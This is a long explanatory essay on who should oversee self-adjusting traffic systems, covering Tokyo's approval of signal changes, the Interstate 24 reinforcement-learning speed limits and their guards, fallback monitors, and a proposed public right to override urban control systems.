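Miovision says that conventional retiming often happens only every three to five years, can take months and costs $3,000 to $5,000 a junction. At that price, retiming all of Boston's signals once would cost between $2.7 million and $4.5 million, which helps explain why cities put it off. Much of the time and money goes on preparing data, moving it between separate tools and visiting the site. Software can do all of this and still leave the decision to an engineer, which weakens the argument that approval makes retiming slow.

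### Tokyo's division of work

Under Tokyo's plan for self-adjusting traffic signals, the software will ask staff for approval only when something like an accident causes an abnormal jam. The plan covers the roughly 8,000 signals that the police control centre already operates remotely. The rest of the city's 16,000 signals run on fixed timings. According to Newspim, the software will forecast congestion 30 minutes ahead where main roads meet and adjust the lights early. At smaller junctions, it will respond to vehicles as it detects them.

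Part of this arrangement was already in use by October 2023, when a police official named Kodama described it at a congestion meeting (Tokyo Metropolitan Government minutes, October 2023). Software proposed longer signal cycles at important junctions during abnormal jams, and a member of staff checked each proposal and decided whether to act. The police hoped to automate the equivalent changes at ordinary junctions, where staff were lengthening green lights by hand.

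The police don't reserve the cycle itself for people. Kodama's slides give the formula that the routine control uses:

cycle = 1.5 × lost time / (1 − load)

The load is the arriving traffic plus the queue, as a share of the junction's capacity. If a junction loses 12 seconds per cycle, a load of 0.80 gives a 90-second cycle and a load of 0.85 gives a 120-second cycle. The forecasting program Kodama described would also lengthen the cycle automatically, before a jam forms. So on an ordinary morning, software may make a change that, after a crash, it could only propose for an engineer's approval.

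The slides list two obstacles to automating the response to abnormal jams: the software needs to detect the jams more accurately, and a longer cycle can upset coordination with other signals. If one junction moves to a 120-second cycle while its neighbours stay at 90 seconds, its green starts 30 seconds later relative to theirs each cycle, so the offset between them is no longer fixed.

Detection was a problem. In one case, the software proposed a change after the jam had eased, and the adjustment did no good. The police then ruled out proposals in conditions where a longer green light couldn't help, such as when the queue began at a junction further along or when rain was very heavy. Kodama treated all this as work towards better automation, so the Tokyo police may intend to stop requiring approval eventually. Three years later, though, approval is still in the plan. News On Japan's *Tokyo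 to Introduce AI Traffic Signals* describes a trial, under way at about 600 signals since May 2026, of a system that recommends changes after accidents but does not make them itself.

Kyoto Prefectural Police describe a similar procedure, in which staff check a proposal and then carry it out. In a presentation for the 2025 financial year, they also say that AI can't deal with sudden incidents that are difficult to train it on. This is a good reason to have a person decide in an emergency, but it also means that staff then have to judge what are probably the software's least reliable proposals.

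By keeping the same number of staff, Tokyo gives up a saving in staff time that Shanghai is already making. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reports that Shanghai has installed AI signal control at more than 1,200 junctions, and that police who once spent the morning peak adjusting lights by hand now do more enforcement on the street. Xinhua also reports that the software traced a regular jam near Changhai Hospital to the hospital's full car park. This counts against the argument from local knowledge, because an engineer who knows the street is supposed to contribute that kind of insight.

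### How much a person can approve

A signal with a 90-second cycle goes through 960 cycles a day. Even at one timing decision per cycle, 1,000 such signals require 960,000 decisions a day, or about 11 every second. If an engineer spent ten seconds on each decision, most of the traffic it concerned would have moved on before the engineer finished, and the city would need more than 330 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks.

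An engineer can feasibly approve only timing plans, limits on parameters and new versions of the policy, because these last longer than a signal cycle.

Even timing plans can arrive too quickly for engineers to approve each one. If Chaoyang's software produced a new plan for all 62 junctions in every 15- to 20-minute inspection round, engineers would have to approve about 4,500 to 6,000 plans a day, which would take at least 74 hours at a minute each. The real number must be far lower, since most junctions won't need a new plan every round. Haidian's software generates 200 options at a time, but the engineer only has to review the one it selects.

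The work is manageable at a slower pace. Suppose 1,000 signals have five plans each, for different times of the day and week, and an engineer spends half an hour reviewing each plan once a year. That is 20 plans, or 10 hours of work, per working day, which two engineers could handle. Reviewing every plan monthly would take 15 engineers.

| What the engineer approves | What approval keeps | What it gives up |
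|---|---|---|
| Each timing plan | The engineer sees how many seconds every movement and crossing will get | The lights can't respond to anything the plan didn't foresee |
| Limits on parameters, such as the shortest green and the longest cycle | The engineer knows the most extreme value each setting can take, and the lights can still respond quickly | Nobody knows beforehand which timings will run |
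| Each new version of the policy | The city can test the version before use and go back to the previous one | The engineer can't check its effect on every street |

An engineer who approves a range of settings accepts every setting within it. If a side road's green light may last between 10 and 40 seconds, the engineer has agreed to 10 seconds all afternoon, even if nobody expected the software to choose that. Approving a limit is still worthwhile when it protects something definite. Boston, for example, gives pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot road however much traffic there is, and software can easily follow such a rule. It is much harder to set a rule for how long people outside a station should have to wait.

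Approving a version of the policy takes the least work, because one decision can cover every signal in the city. But the engineer is then judging test results, and knowing a particular street helps only if the tests include that street. The main weakness of the case for approval is that it relies on the engineer's local knowledge, while the easier forms of approval make less use of that knowledge.

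Approving each change is harder still with live learning, because a policy that changes after every result has no finished version to approve. The operator would have to freeze the policy between updates, as the older ride-matching systems did. A city that updated its policy once a week would have 52 versions a year to approve, which is possible if the tests are mostly automatic.

### Delay and routine

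The usual objection to approval is that it delays the benefit. How much this matters depends on how long the change would have been useful:

share of benefit lost ≈ time spent waiting / useful life of the change

If a new plan would serve for three years, waiting two weeks for an engineer to approve it loses about 1 per cent of its benefit. The timings for the football crowd arrive so late that they are useful for only five minutes out of 20, which loses 75 per cent. The objection is therefore strong for responses to short events but very weak for plans. Supporters of approval can accept that an engineer need not approve each response to a football match, since an adaptive system can handle it using a fixed rule that the engineer can approve.

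The more serious objection is that approval becomes routine. An engineer who has accepted 50 sensible recommendations will probably look less carefully at the next one, and reviewers in other fields are known to defer to machines. In Seattle, which was testing Green Light at three junctions, a transport department spokesperson told the American Planning Association (2024): "They make recommendations, and we implement them". Engineers could accept every recommendation under that arrangement, though one remark to a magazine doesn't show that Seattle's did. Routine approval is more likely when approving is quick, and Miovision advertises that engineers can review and deploy a plan in a few clicks.

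Supporters reply that a slow change can be tested and undone even if the engineer was careless. In Boston, a new timing stays in place long enough for the city to compare traffic before and after. According to the City of Boston's *Project Green Light*, the traffic-data company INRIX helps evaluate the results, so the city doesn't rely only on Google to judge Google's advice. If a change fails, the engineer knows which one it was and can restore the old timing. Finding the cause of a problem is much harder when software alters several settings at dozens of junctions every few minutes.

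This is a good argument for making changes slowly, but it doesn't show that a person has to approve them. Software could change one plan at a time, wait two weeks and restore the old timing if delay had risen. That would have caught many of Boston's failures, but not the longer cycle outside the station, because that change saved drivers time and the software would have counted it as a success.

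## The case for freedom to act within fixed limits

A city could rule out the longer cycle at the station junction in advance, without reviewing any timing plans. If it decided that pedestrians there should wait no more than 35 seconds on average, and each cycle had 20 seconds of crossing time, the formula for the average wait would exclude any cycle longer than 106 seconds, a limit that software can apply all day.

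Supporters of this arrangement want officials and engineers to approve the limits on a system and the tests it must pass before it goes into service. The system could then change lights or signs within those limits without anyone's consent. Supporters agree that a public authority should decide whose time matters, but they want it to decide once, in a rule that anybody can read. A fixed limit also applies to every plan, so it doesn't depend on an engineer staying alert.

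Guards and fallbacks enforce the limits. A guard is a fixed rule outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions beyond a set limit. A fallback is a simple mode that engineers have already tested, such as fixed signal timings, and the system returns to it when something is wrong. Both matter most for learned policies, because it is hard to check how they select actions.

### How a program learns to run a signal

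In reinforcement learning, the state is what the program observes. At a junction, this might be 12 cars queuing on the main road, which has a green light, and 4 on the side road. The action is what the program does next, such as keeping the green for another ten seconds or switching. After each action it receives a reward, in this example minus one point for every car still queuing. The program is trained to find the policy that earns the highest total reward over time, so it can learn to accept a short delay now that prevents a longer one later.

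One of the simplest methods, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. It updates the estimate after every trial:

Q(state, action) ← Q(state, action) + α × [ reward + γ × Q(next state, best action) − Q(state, action) ]

This has the same form as Lyft's update, with α and γ in the same roles, except that it estimates the value of an action instead of a place.

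Suppose Q is −60 for keeping the green and −59.5 for switching, so the policy is to switch. This time the program keeps the green anyway. Ten seconds later 14 cars are queuing, which gives a reward of −14, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of −40. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the new estimate for keeping the green is

−60 + 0.1 × [ −14 + 0.9 × (−40) + 60 ] = −60 + 0.1 × 10 = −59

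The policy has changed because it now looks better to keep the light green than to switch it. A single result may be luck, and training takes many thousands of trials.

The program found the improvement only because it tried the action that looked worse. Researchers call this exploration. A bad trial holds people up at a real junction but not in a simulator. Policies for speed-limit signs usually come from simulators too, according to *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026).

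A table of estimates is practical only when there are few states. Five sensor readings with 100 possible values each would need ten billion rows. Larger systems therefore use a neural network, a program that calculates its output from the readings using many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers instead of table entries.

Once the policy works in the simulator, its owner can freeze it or let it keep learning in use. A frozen policy keeps any errors it learned from the simulator. Live learning can correct those errors, but it involves experimenting on real drivers and changes the policy after it has been tested. A guard works in either case because it is separate from the policy. For example, a guard can block any speed limit of 70 mph or more, whatever the policy has learned.

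### Sixty-seven controllers near Nashville

The fullest example on a public road is on Interstate 24, a motorway between Nashville and Murfreesboro that carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. On 8 March 2024, a team led from Vanderbilt University put a policy learned in a simulator in charge of the motorway's variable speed limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, call this the first field deployment of its kind. "Multi-agent" means that many controllers each choose their own action.

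The system has 67 controllers over 17 miles, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, one for each gantry above the road. The gantries are about half a mile apart. Every 30 seconds, each controller posts a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, for a total of almost 193,000 decisions a day. Zhang and colleagues put the total for the first six months at about 35 million decisions, affecting 28 million trips. Gigax reports in *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* that the count had reached 70 million after a year.

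The signs mainly warn drivers. Someone approaching a jam sees 60, 50, 40 and then 30, and has time to slow down before reaching the queue.

Each controller uses five numbers. Two are the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor) at its own sensor, and two are the same readings from the next controller upstream, where the traffic comes from. The fifth is the limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen, so the controllers act in sequence, starting with the one furthest downstream and working back against the traffic. No controller receives readings from further away, and all 67 use the same policy.

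The reward has three parts:

reward = wₐ × adaptability + wₛ × safety + wₘ × mobility

The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term favours a smooth series of reductions before the end of a queue, and the mobility term favours a high limit when the road is clear. The weights w set how much each term counts. People chose those weights, and a bad choice would produce a policy that serves drivers badly despite its high score.

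### From the simulator to the road

The team trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch of Interstate 24 with eight controllers upstream of a busy slip road. Each simulated run lasted two hours. In the first hour, traffic arrived at 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour, enough to cause a jam where the slip road joined. In the second hour, the flow halved and the jam cleared. The team assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would deliberately obey the signs, but a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind.

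The training method, Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization, makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected, and limits how much any one update can change the policy. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it trains stably and has relatively few settings to tune. They then tested the policy on a simulation of the whole westbound road, with 34 controllers, several bottlenecks and different levels of obedience.

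Starting in a simulator was partly a necessity. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) reports that supply problems delayed the sensors and gantries, so the system had no data from them to learn from. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) recommends beginning to build the model only once the sensors produce reliable data.

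The team transferred the policy to the real road without retraining it there. They first ran it in shadow mode, in which the policy received live readings from Interstate 24 and produced speed limits that drivers never saw. Engineers watched the output and refined the algorithm around the policy until they were satisfied.

Simulated traffic differed from real traffic. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and from the rush hour on each of ten real days. They compared every pair of samples using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which the values in one sample would have to move to match the other. For example, if two samples were identical except that every speed in one was 5 mph higher, their speeds would be 5 mph apart.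 The simulated runs closely resembled each other, the real days varied more, and the largest distances were between simulated and real traffic. The road's sensors also reported every 30 seconds, while the simulated ones reported every minute.

Zhang and colleagues considered the policy robust to this mismatch because the guards seldom had to override it. Rare overrides mean that the policy usually stays within its limits, but they are weak evidence of robustness because it could still choose poor speeds within those limits.

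### Four limits and who set them

The system enforces four limits:

| Limit | Where it comes from | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers never meet a drop of more than 10 mph from one sign to the next | The US manual on traffic signs and signals | Removes the forbidden speeds before the policy chooses | If the next sign shows 40, the policy can choose only 30, 40 or 50 |
| The posted speed stays close to the actual speed | The traffic management centre | If the policy chooses 30, or chooses 70 in dense traffic, replaces that with the traffic speed rounded up to the next ten, subject to the 10 mph rule | The policy chooses 30 but traffic is moving at 43, so the sign shows 50 |
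| No sign exceeds the maximum for its stretch of road | The state transport department, and operators during roadworks or other special events | Lowers the posted speed to the maximum | The policy chooses 70 on a 55 mph stretch, so the sign shows 55 |
| No single sign shows a higher speed than the signs on both sides of it | Local design requirements | Replaces the higher speed with a neighbour's | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

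This is close to what supporters of fixed limits have in mind. Each limit has an identifiable source, and an official can approve it without understanding the neural network. The traffic centre's own software checks the speeds again before it posts them.

An official approving a guard should still check its code, which the team has published, as well as its description. In the last row, the 2025 paper replaces the middle speed with the higher of its two neighbours, while the 2024 paper uses the lower, which would give 30, 30, 50. Both versions satisfy the requirement, but a driver would see a different sign.

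Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy ran the signs without an override up to 98 per cent of the time across all hours of the day, excluding signs with a lower maximum speed. With those signs included, the policy's share was 81 per cent westbound and 87 per cent eastbound, mostly because it kept choosing 70 mph where the road allowed less. Even without them, its share fell to 93 per cent in the westbound rush hour and 86.5 per cent in the eastbound one. Guards therefore replaced about one in seven decisions in the eastbound rush hour, when the decisions mattered most. These figures understate the limits' effect because they exclude speeds that the 10 mph rule removed before the policy chose.

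Limits can also rule out useful designs. The traffic centre wanted posted speeds to match actual speeds so that it could easily explain them to drivers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents "more exotic wave dissipation designs". A stop-and-go wave can dissolve if the cars behind it slow down early, because fewer of them then reach it. A Dutch algorithm called SPECIALIST slows cars in this way, and in a trial on the A12 motorway it resolved nearly 80 per cent of the waves for which it switched on.

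*Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) models a 5.6-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24 on eight congested days and finds that ideal speed limits could have removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay, or 59 per cent. No real system would achieve that, and the matching rule is only one reason. But Tennessee may well be accepting somewhat longer journeys in exchange for speed limits that make sense to drivers, the kind of choice supporters want people to make.

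### Compared with the old rules

Interstate 24 had variable speed limits before the learned policy. From September 2023, the same control software posted them using human-written rules that based the limit on the actual speed of traffic. Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the latest version of those rules, which had been updated several times to respond faster.

The accuracy of warnings was tested on a four-mile stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. The data came from seven westbound signs between 6 and 10 a.m. on 15 weekdays in June 2024. The learned policy controlled the signs while the old rules ran in shadow mode, so both were tested on the same traffic, but the learned policy had already influenced that traffic.

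A warning was due whenever a vehicle would drop below 30 mph before reaching the next sign, and it counted as successful if the sign showed 30 as the vehicle passed. The learned policy succeeded 88.6 per cent of the time and the old rules 74.4 per cent, so missed warnings fell by more than half. The difference in success rates is 14 percentage points, reported in the paper's abstract as a 14 per cent improvement. False warnings, where traffic never fell to within 10 mph of the posted 30, stayed at about 1.6 per cent of the warnings given, so the gain didn't come from warning indiscriminately.

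Measuring with cameras made a large difference to the result. The policy appeared to succeed 98 per cent of the time when the team judged it with the same roadside radar that supplied its readings. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so it misses some of the slow traffic that the policy also misses. Better data also improved the policy itself. Its success rate rose to 94 per cent in a test that gave it camera readings instead of radar, without retraining.

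The second comparison measured how quickly the signs reacted to non-recurrent congestion, which is caused by crashes and other unusual events. The team labelled 546 cases by hand in data from January to June 2024. The old rules took 2.15 minutes on average, and the learned policy cut that by 75 per cent, to a little over half a minute. On a carriageway carrying 6,000 vehicles an hour, about 160 vehicles would pass in the time saved. Reports in the traffic centre's database came more than nine minutes after the congestion began, and some staff now check the cameras when the signs change unexpectedly.

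The policy did well against a real competitor, although the researchers who built it also measured its performance. The results cover warnings and reaction times, and the evidence on crashes is much less clear.

### Whether the policy kept learning

The policy almost certainly did not learn while in service. Both papers describe a policy developed in simulation and then run with safeguards, and changes reached the road through new software releases. By December 2024 there had been 16 releases, which included refinements to the speed-limit algorithm, new functions and new data sources. Each version ran on live data in a test environment for about a month, then had to pass a checklist of responses at the traffic centre.

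The Tennessee Department of Transportation describes no way for the speed-limit policy on Interstate 24 to update itself. It does write that the system is "now learning from real-world scenarios", but this refers to the wider decision-support software, which can also recommend diversions, and may mean that engineers use data from the road to improve later versions. Interstate 24 is therefore evidence for a frozen policy inside fixed limits, but it is little evidence on whether guards would be enough if the policy kept learning while in use.

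### Crashes and delay

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent. That figure combines two changes. Crashes while the signs showed a reduced speed fell by 14 per cent, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, compared with times in the previous year when the signs would have shown one. Crashes at other times rose by 12 per cent, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The combined total hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 crashes a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, fell by half, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

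The learned policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the year after the change (June 2023 to June 2024), so most of any benefit must have come from the older rules. Variable speed limits have reduced crashes elsewhere too. A Belgian study that Zhang and colleagues cite found 18 per cent fewer injury crashes. On a stretch of motorway in Virginia, the rate of fatal and injury crashes fell by 22 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026).

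Later results come from the University of Tennessee, outside the development team, though the state transport department paid for the work. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used other motorways around Nashville to estimate how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the new speed-limit and lane-control signs. They found 14 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than expected and 10 to 18 per cent fewer injury crashes, depending on severity.

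But congestion got worse in the first year with the signs, beginning 20 to 30 minutes earlier in the rush hour and lasting 30 to 60 minutes longer. Peak delay per mile rose by about 10 per cent eastbound and 41 per cent westbound. Gu and Han think the system's cautious settings probably contributed, but more people were also driving into Nashville.

In the learned policy's first full year, from July 2024 to June 2025, the average westbound rush-hour journey shortened from 32.5 to 31.4 minutes, and the eastbound one stayed at 25.3. Secondary crashes rose from 78 to 96, still below the 116 and 97 of the two years before the signs. The comparison is rough because Gu and Han don't separate the learned policy from the older rules, and annual crash totals this small vary by chance. But the totals give no sign that the learned policy's more accurate warnings have led to fewer crashes than the older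 rules did.

The two economic assessments also differ widely. The Tennessee Department of Transportation estimates $4.98 of benefit for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimate $1.13. Gu and Han assume a shorter life for the equipment, count no saving in travel time and value the avoided crashes at about a third as much. Both estimates cover the whole set of road technology, so neither gives a separate value for the policy.

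### Dangers that nobody listed

A guard protects only against the dangers its designers foresaw. The four guards on Interstate 24 compare speeds along the road at one moment, and none of them restricts how a sign changes over time. If the signs before and after it show 60, a sign could alternate between 50 and 60 every 30 seconds without violating any of the guards. There is no evidence that this has happened.

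The Tennessee Department of Transportation warns of a related problem when software recommends diversions. The software sends drivers to a clear parallel road, the road fills up, and the software sends them back, sometimes within two minutes. This oscillation was so severe in an earlier project on the Long Island Expressway in New York that engineers had to fix it before they could evaluate the system. Each recommendation may look sensible, so a guard that checks them one at a time would let them all through.

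Guards can also fail together with the policy. Suppose a radar unit keeps reporting an empty road and a speed of 65 mph when traffic there has stopped. The policy would probably post 70, and the speed-matching guard would allow it because it uses the same readings.

Supporters reply that people can add a guard, such as a limit on how often a sign may change, whenever testing or experience reveals a gap. Shadow mode helps to find common problems but is much less useful for rare ones, since a month of testing has only about an 8 per cent chance of including an event that happens once a year.

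A better reply is to guard against the bad outcome, whatever causes it. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a general design for this, called the Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the danger arrives, while recovery is still possible.

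For example, suppose a street between two junctions has room for 30 cars, and a longer queue would block the junction behind. Cars arrive at 0.3 a second. The learned policy makes a decision every 20 seconds, and the fallback needs 10 seconds to stop the other traffic and give this street a green light. The monitor lets the learned policy keep the light red only if

queue + 0.3 × (20 + 10) ≤ 30

With 20 cars in the queue, the left side is 29, so the policy is allowed to keep the light red. Twenty seconds later there are 26 cars and the left side is 35, so the fallback takes over. The queue grows to 29 while the lights change, and then shrinks, because cars leave on green at 0.5 a second. The street never fills up, and the monitor works the same way whether the policy was badly trained, had a software fault or faced traffic that nobody had simulated.

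The guarantee holds only if cars arrive no faster than assumed and the detectors work. If cars arrive at 0.4 a second, the first decision already allows 32 cars into a street with room for 30. A broken detector makes the calculation unreliable, so the monitor ideally needs a sensor that the learned policy doesn't use. Engineers can allow for faster arrivals by making the monitor more cautious, but then the fallback takes over more often and the city benefits less from the learned policy.

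This design also covers only outcomes that somebody can define and measure, such as a blocked junction. An unfair distribution of waiting time is harder to define, and the fallback's fixed timings might also be unfair.

### When the road changes

A frozen policy that works well when it enters service may no longer suit the road two years later. A new housing estate may change where traffic comes from, or drivers may learn to ignore the signs. The policy on Interstate 24 is partly protected against such changes because it responds to local speed and occupancy rather than to a forecast for a particular day. But the team measured its warnings three months after launch, which was too early to show whether they get worse over time.

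The simplest answer is to retrain the policy and release a new version. People approve the tests, and any version that passes may run. On Interstate 24 the main test takes about a month. If a version stays useful for a year, a month's wait loses about 8 per cent of the benefit. That loss is acceptable if the road changes slowly and somebody notices the drift in time. If a bridge closes suddenly, the city has to rely on the guards and the fallback until a new version passes.

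Organic traffic control tries to shorten the wait by letting the system create and test its own rules. Holger Prothmann, Sven Tomforde, Christian Müller-Schloer and colleagues developed it in Germany as part of organic computing, a research field with much the same aims as IBM's autonomic computing. Each junction has three layers:

1. An ordinary signal controller runs the lights with its current settings.
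2. A learning program watches the traffic and chooses the settings from a collection of rules. A rule might give a certain set of green times when the main road carries 700 to 900 vehicles an hour and the side road 200 to 300. The program measures the delay that follows and adjusts its estimate of how good the rule is.
3. When no rule fits the traffic, a search program generates possible settings, in the same way as Miovision's genetic algorithm, and tries them in a simulator. The best result becomes a new rule.

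The lights use the closest existing rule while the search runs. If the search tries 200 settings and each takes five seconds to simulate, a new rule is ready in about 17 minutes. No person approves the new rule, but the system tests it in the simulator before using it on real traffic.

This puts organic traffic control between a frozen policy and unrestricted live learning. The second layer learns on the street, but it can try only rules that have already passed a test. It can also correct some of the simulator's errors. If a new rule causes longer delays on the street than in the simulator, the program lowers its estimate of the rule and chooses it less often. The first drivers to encounter the rule still face the longer delays.

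The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic, including models of real junctions in Hamburg. This is a reasonable start, but a limited test, because the system's main safeguard is also a simulator. Simulation can show that the search finds good timings for the modelled junction, but not how often a rule that passes would fail on a real street because the model was wrong.

The simulator's omissions matter even more. If it counts only vehicle delay, the 120-second cycle outside the station will pass. The city would still need its 106-second limit, and the search would have to reject any longer cycle before the simulator scored it. Approving such a system therefore means approving the simulator as well as the limits. An official who checks only the limits leaves much of the decision to whoever built the simulator.

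## The case for public power to stop and redirect the system

The officials who approve limits and simulators, and the engineers who review timing plans, usually work for the authority that runs the signals. Advocates of public power over these systems object that nobody in this arrangement represents the people who wait. They argue that choosing who waits is a political decision, so residents or their representatives should be able to stop a self-tuning system and have its objective changed, even when the operator is satisfied with it.

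### Whose time counts

Suppose a junction can either hold a bus carrying 40 people for 10 seconds or hold 20 cars carrying 24 people in total for 15 seconds. Software that minimises vehicle delay holds the bus, because that adds 10 vehicle-seconds of delay rather than 300. It would hold the cars if it counted people instead, since holding the cars adds 360 person-seconds of delay and holding the bus adds 400.

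Boston's former Chief of Streets also believes that software can't settle such a choice, but he wants an accountable engineer to make it. Supporters of public power reply that the engineer answers to a department, which may measure its own success by how far vehicle delay has fallen. A stop button in the control room doesn't help much either, because operators use it when something breaks, and lights that reduce vehicle delay by making pedestrians wait longer are doing what the operator asked for.

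Cugurullo (2020), a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, asks in *Urban Artificial Intelligence* "for whose purpose" cities should use software that acts without supervision. Cugurullo is particularly concerned about "city brains", platforms that manage a service across a whole city. Alibaba's City Brain began by using hundreds of cameras to control traffic lights, and the company expected to extend it to planning, health, safety and governance. Cugurullo sees a large difference between a program that picks a route for one car and one that picks a strategy for a city, because choosing a strategy for a city requires a judgement about what is good for its residents.

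Cugurullo's evidence comes from Masdar City, a new town in Abu Dhabi, where he did ten months of fieldwork. In 2009 the state company building the town introduced driverless pods that followed sensors in the road between fixed stations. Ten years later, with the same people in charge, it was trying out a shuttle that senses its surroundings and chooses its own route. The company receives a share of the revenue from sales of technologies it has helped to test, and he thinks this explains why it stopped expanding the pods and turned to autonomous cars, which more countries wanted.

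Cugurullo's study of Masdar supports only the claim that the owner of an urban system can have purposes its passengers don't share and may never have heard about. He doesn't propose a public power to override such systems. Masdar is also an extreme case, a state project under an authoritarian government, and an elected city council faces pressures that Masdar's rulers don't.

### A forty-dollar toll

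In December 2017 Virginia began charging solo drivers to use Interstate 66 inside the Washington Beltway during rush hour. Software raised or lowered the toll every few minutes according to traffic, while cars with at least two people travelled free. Within two days the toll for a trip of about ten miles had reached $40. Many drivers were furious, but state officials replied that the system was working as intended.

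They were right about that. The toll was meant to keep traffic moving at 45 mph or more, and it did so by rising until enough drivers stayed away. Suppose the road has room for 1,000 solo drivers an hour, and that 1,500 would pay $10, 1,200 would pay $20 and 1,000 would pay $40. The software has to charge $40 to keep traffic moving, so the high toll is not a fault that an engineer could repair.

A $20 toll cap would let in 200 more cars an hour and slow the road for everyone, including people in buses and shared cars. So the public had a choice between a fast road for those who could share a car or afford the toll and a slower road that more people could afford. A decent argument for the toll is that it gave many solo drivers a new option, since they had previously been barred from the road for most of the rush hour. But that argument is about what the road is for, which the toll software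 can't help settle.

The power to stop the software would not have settled who should get to use the road either. If the state had switched off the price, it would have had to open the road to everyone or ban solo drivers again. Each option favours some travellers, so any public right to stop a system also has to come with a rule for what replaces it.

### Three levels of override

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, sets out such a right in detail. Mushkani, a researcher in Montreal, wants it to cover traffic signals, electricity networks and heating in public buildings. It has three levels:

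| Level | Who can use it | When | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | The engineer on duty | There is an immediate risk to safety or to the system itself | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality passes an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | The harm is substantial, persistent or built into the system | 30 days |

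The first level is ordinary supervision with a time limit. The other two are new because they let someone stop a system that has no fault. Any resident can request an override, but only the official or the board can impose a pause or a hold. Each override must cite the measure that passed its threshold, although an engineer who suspects immediate danger can act first and provide the evidence later. The city then publishes a notice, a machine-readable log and a report on what happened.

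A 30-day hold doesn't change the system's objective. If nobody alters the policy during the hold, the same signal timings return on day 31 and the same people wait. Mushkani therefore requires a plan for reducing the harm whenever the board imposes a hold. In practice, residents would use that plan to redirect the system rather than just pause it.

### The monitors

Four kinds of monitor can trigger an override, including ones that predict hazards per hour, count the minutes each day when a facility is inaccessible to a particular group, and track service quality, such as how evenly buses are spaced. Mushkani suggests thresholds of 0.0001 hazards an hour and 30 minutes of inaccessibility a day, but wants each city to choose its own after public discussion.

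The hazard threshold amounts to one event every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. Whether it applies to each junction or to the whole city matters a lot. If 1,000 junctions each had hazards at half the threshold rate, none would trigger an override, but there would be a hazard somewhere in the city every 20 hours on average.

The fourth monitor, the disparity ratio, compares the harm to a designated group with the harm to everyone else:

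D = (harm to the group ÷ the group's baseline) / (harm to others ÷ their baseline)

The baseline allows for the size of each group. For example, suppose 200 people cross outside a day centre for older people in an hour and wait 200 minutes in total, while 1,000 people at other crossings wait 600 minutes in total. The average wait is 1 minute for the first group and 0.6 minutes for the second, so D is about 1.67. Mushkani's suggested threshold is 1.2, so this crossing would qualify for a pause.

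Mushkani also offers a proof that if the replacement mode keeps D below the threshold at every step, D for the whole period stays below it too. This doesn't follow unless the relative size of the two baselines stays constant. Suppose 100 older people and 10 others cross in the first hour, when everybody waits 90 seconds, and 10 older people and 100 others cross in the second, when everybody waits 10 seconds. D is 1 in both hours. But over the two hours, older people wait 83 seconds on average and the others 17, a ratio of nearly 5. A city would therefore have to monitor the whole day as well as each hour.

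### What replaces the system

An override switches traffic lights to fixed fallback timings, with a green for pedestrians in every cycle even if nobody has pressed the button. Pedestrians should never face a red longer than 60 seconds, and buses get priority on chosen routes.

The city would agree on the thresholds and fallbacks before the system goes into service, through what Mushkani calls a Deliberative Audit Method. Officials and community groups first decide which services need protection. They then use past traffic data on a map to see who would have waited, run the system in shadow mode, and rehearse an override in a tabletop exercise. The city then publishes its reasons for going ahead. The International Transport Forum and others also support outside audits of transport algorithms, but in Mushkani's method residents' organisations also help decide what the audit looks for.

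Mushkani tried parts of the method with city staff and with organisations representing older people, disabled people and tenants of subsidised housing. They helped choose the monitors and rehearsed the escalation rules, but they did not endorse any particular threshold, so the figure of 1.2 is still Mushkani's own.

### Sixteen simulated junctions

Mushkani tested the traffic version on a simulated four-by-four street grid. The normal controller favoured vehicle flow. An override began if the median pedestrian wait near sensitive places went above 60 seconds, or if buses became too unevenly spaced.

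| | Normal control | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds |
| Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 seconds | 54.6 seconds |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 seconds | 54.2 seconds |
| Mean deviation from planned bus spacing | 1.59 minutes | 0.87 minutes |

The average pedestrian saved 48.2 seconds and the average vehicle lost 6.0. If each vehicle carried one person, the override saved time overall as long as there were fewer than about eight vehicles for every pedestrian. On a busy road in an outer suburb, it could easily add more delay than it removed.

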